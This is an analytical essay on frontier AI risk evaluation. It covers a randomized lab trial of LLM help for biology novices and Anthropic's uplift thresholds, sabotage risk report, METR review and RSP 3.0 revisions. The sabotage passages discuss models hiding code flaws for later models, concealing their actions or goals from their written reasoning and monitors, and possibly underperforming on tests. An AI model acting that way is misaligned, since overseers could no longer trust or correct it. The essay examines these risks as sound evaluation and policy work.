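Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in February 2026. They describe it as the largest and longest randomized trial of whether language models help novices with complex biology in a physical laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio helped fund the study and each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design. Luca Righetti, one of the senior authors, had praised Anthropic's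 openness about Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier.

The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. For eight weeks from 26 June 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that model part of the work of making a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

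The trial covered both models that Anthropic released in May 2025. At the start, participants could use the Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series along with the leading models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They got GPT-5 on 7 August and Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. They could switch between models at any time, so the results apply to the mid-2025 models as a group and don't separate Sonnet 4 from Opus 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not included, but it is older and weaker, so it presumably would not have helped more.

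| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Core tasks, pooled estimate | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task of this kind, pooled estimate | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The group with language models did slightly worse on the main measure, but nine successes in total are far too few to show a difference either way. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore fitted a statistical model afterwards that pooled all five tasks, which produced the last two rows of the table. From this model, they estimated a probability of about 86% that language models help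 with a typical task.

Other results also suggest a modest benefit. People with models reached more of the intermediate stages and led on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They also finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong answers on the task that required working with genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

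The trial also bears on the argument about hands-on skill. Very few novices finished the whole core sequence, fewer than experts had forecast, which supports the view that laboratory work is a serious obstacle. But more than half of those without a model completed the cell culture task, which the researchers had expected to be difficult, so the obstacle evidently varies a great deal between tasks.

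### How the trial compares with the 2.8× limit

Anthropic had devised its 2.8× limit for a real-world trial before applying it to written plans, so the limit suits a laboratory study better. All three intervals in the table end below 2.8. At the control group's success rate, an uplift of 2.8× would have meant about 14 people with models completing the core tasks, but only four did. On its face, this supports leaving Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. It also suggests that the 2.53× uplift Anthropic measured for Opus 4 on written plans overstated how much the model would help in practice.

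The comparison is looser than the numbers make it look. The estimate of 1.42× is for one task, while an attacker would have to get through a whole series of them. If a model raised the chance of success by the same factor at each of n independent tasks, the overall uplift would be

overall uplift = (uplift per task)ⁿ

For three tasks this gives 1.42³, or about 2.9×, just over the limit. Hong and colleagues did not see such compounding, since their pooled estimate for the core tasks was lower, at 1.32×. But so few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed it. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through from start to finish.

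Ho and Berg had warned in June 2025 that a laboratory trial could err in either direction, and both concerns apply here. The organisers supplied equipment that a real attacker would have to find, which may have made success easier for everyone. But the participants had eight weeks, while the attackers in Anthropic's policy have up to a year. The participants also couldn't study outside the sessions and had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of them never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A determined person with more time and practice might get much more out of the same model.

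The models may also have been less forthcoming than those in Anthropic's own trials. Hong and colleagues report that the safety classifiers were off, but turning off classifiers does not remove a model's training to refuse. They caution that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

The trial ended three months after Anthropic released Sonnet 4, and its results came out six months after that. The results can suggest that the Sonnet 4 decision did no harm, but they can't provide the margin Anthropic needed to show in May 2025. They are also compatible with precaution on Opus 4, because an uplift of 2.6× was still just inside the interval and Anthropic had declined to clear that model at 2.53×.

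Anthropic called the evidence ambiguous. It also pointed out that such studies take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time the results are ready. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 before this study appeared.

### Arguing for low risk in prose

Anthropic had meanwhile tried a different way of defending a safety conclusion, publishing a pilot report in October 2025 on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's autonomous actions contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) concluded that for Opus 4 this risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". The policy did not require the report, because Anthropic had already found that Opus 4 was below AI R&D-4, the threshold that would have required one. The report does not cover people using the model to make weapons.

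The argument has no pass mark. Anthropic made three general claims:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks that require more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It can't reliably hide what it is doing while it carries out complex tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic then examined nine routes by which sabotage could lead to disaster, such as a model hiding a flaw in code for a later model to exploit. For each, it said how much of the reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, the model's apparent goals, Anthropic's monitoring or something specific to that route. It used test scores only as supporting evidence, and admitted it wasn't confident it had obtained the model's best performance on the sabotage tests. It gave no precise probability, because it did not think anyone understood the routes well enough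 for its staff to agree on one.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had access to an unredacted version of the report, further internal evidence and interviews with staff. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low but disputed some of the steps in Anthropic's argument. They thought it plausible that Opus 4 could reliably do many hour-long software tasks with very expensive supporting software. They also thought it could in theory be pursuing bad goals in ways that its written reasoning would not reveal. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them.

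This exchange gave the public a complete argument and an outside judgement of it, which the biological assessments had not done. The reviewers could say which step they doubted and whether the doubt changed the conclusion. Anthropic published nothing comparable on Sonnet 4 and biology, even though its policy did depend on the answer in that case.

But METR still wrote that the report would benefit from spelling out which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what finding would have changed the conclusion. Stein-Perlman had asked for much the same thing in June. METR had seen the unpublished material and agreed with the result, so secrecy can't be the whole reason the criteria were unclear. Anthropic had partly identified the critical evidence by naming the four supports for its conclusion (the model's limits, its goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring and security)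 and saying that a substantial weakening of any one could raise the risk substantially.

The practice continued in March 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed a report of the same kind on Opus 4.6. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from its models' unintended behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity testing. A conclusion argued in prose can evidently change with new evidence, but nobody outside Anthropic could have said beforehand how serious an incident would have to be to change it.

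### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic generalized from these difficulties when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, saying in its post on version 3.0 that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but Anthropic could not tell whether they had passed it. It gave the example of biology, where its models now pass most of the tests that it can run quickly and easily. Those tests therefore no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high either.

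This concedes much of what the critics had said in 2025. In June, Ho and Berg had reached nearly the same view of the tests, and Stein-Perlman had complained that high scores did not support the conclusion that a model was safe. Anthropic treated the difficulty as a limit of evaluation science, while the critics thought the company could at least have explained which results it was relying on. Both can be right, because a company that can't determine the score at which a model becomes dangerous can still say what score it would accept.

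Under the new version, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its models' capabilities, the threats they might pose and the protections in place, and assesses the overall risk. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publicly explain how the model changes that analysis. Anthropic also replaced some firm commitments with public goals that it grades itself on. The Risk Reports make the sabotage report's method standard practice. As a result of these changes, the public can read more of Anthropic's argument but has fewer fixed standards to test it against.

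The weapons categories also changed. Anthropic's model summaries define them as follows.

| Category | What the model could do | Main difference from the 2025 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Significantly help people who have only basic technical training to create and deploy chemical or biological weapons that could well cause a catastrophe | Covers no radiological or nuclear weapons, and states the scale of damage |
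| CB-2 | Significantly help moderately resourced teams backed by experts create and deploy weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | No longer limited to state programmes |

The phrase "create and deploy" in CB-1 resolves one small ambiguity, because it implies that help with a single stage is not enough. The larger ambiguity remains, because "significantly" still has no figure and the description names no test that would show that a model falls short.

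Anthropic later reworded CB-2 as well. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the threshold in version 3.3 depends on whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification. Read literally, the new wording sounds like a higher bar, since a model could significantly help a team of experts without being able to replace the best of them.

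Anthropic anticipated the objection that the rewrite abandoned hard requirements just as they were about to apply. It answered that some of the safeguards it had envisaged for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It said it could have defined ASL-4 in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. This is a fair defence of changing the required safeguards, but it doesn't explain why the new categories come without stated test results. Stating them would take little effort and need no cooperation from other companies or governments.

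The policy gives outsiders a larger role in checking the argument. Version 3.0 requires external review of Risk Reports in some circumstances, though Anthropic said its models at the time did not yet require it. According to Anthropic's log of changes, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request such reviews and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers from April 2026. The Trust had no such power when Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4.

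### Clearer criteria for AI research than for biology

By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the automated tests Anthropic used to rule out AI research capabilities. The company relied heavily on a survey of 16 of its researchers, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level colleague within three months. Later in the year, Anthropic reported a clearer standard. It had built a test from real engineering problems its staff had solved, and it thought a model able to substitute for its research staff would score 85%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%. Critics had wanted Anthropic to publish a similar threshold and score for biology.

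Anthropic stopped trying to show that its new models fell below CB-1, so it no longer needed a criterion for that threshold. It still had to explain why each model fell short of CB-2, and it relied mainly on the judgements of expert red-teamers. They found, for example, that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas and made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice. These are sensible things to look for, but Anthropic did not specify what number or severity of errors would have changed the result.

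In September 2026, Anthropic also made a decision much like its earlier one about Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, releasing Opus 5.5 with broad biology safeguards and Sonnet 5.5 with the narrower set it had used for Opus 5. On three automated tests related to CB-1, Sonnet 5.5 scored close to Opus 5.5. Anthropic justified the narrower safeguards with its estimate that Sonnet 5.5 was well below Opus 5.5, and no better than Opus 5, at developing new weapons. It also cited the model's difficulty with long, open-ended research. Anthropic did not say in its summary how much better Sonnet 5.5 would have had to be to need the broader safeguards.
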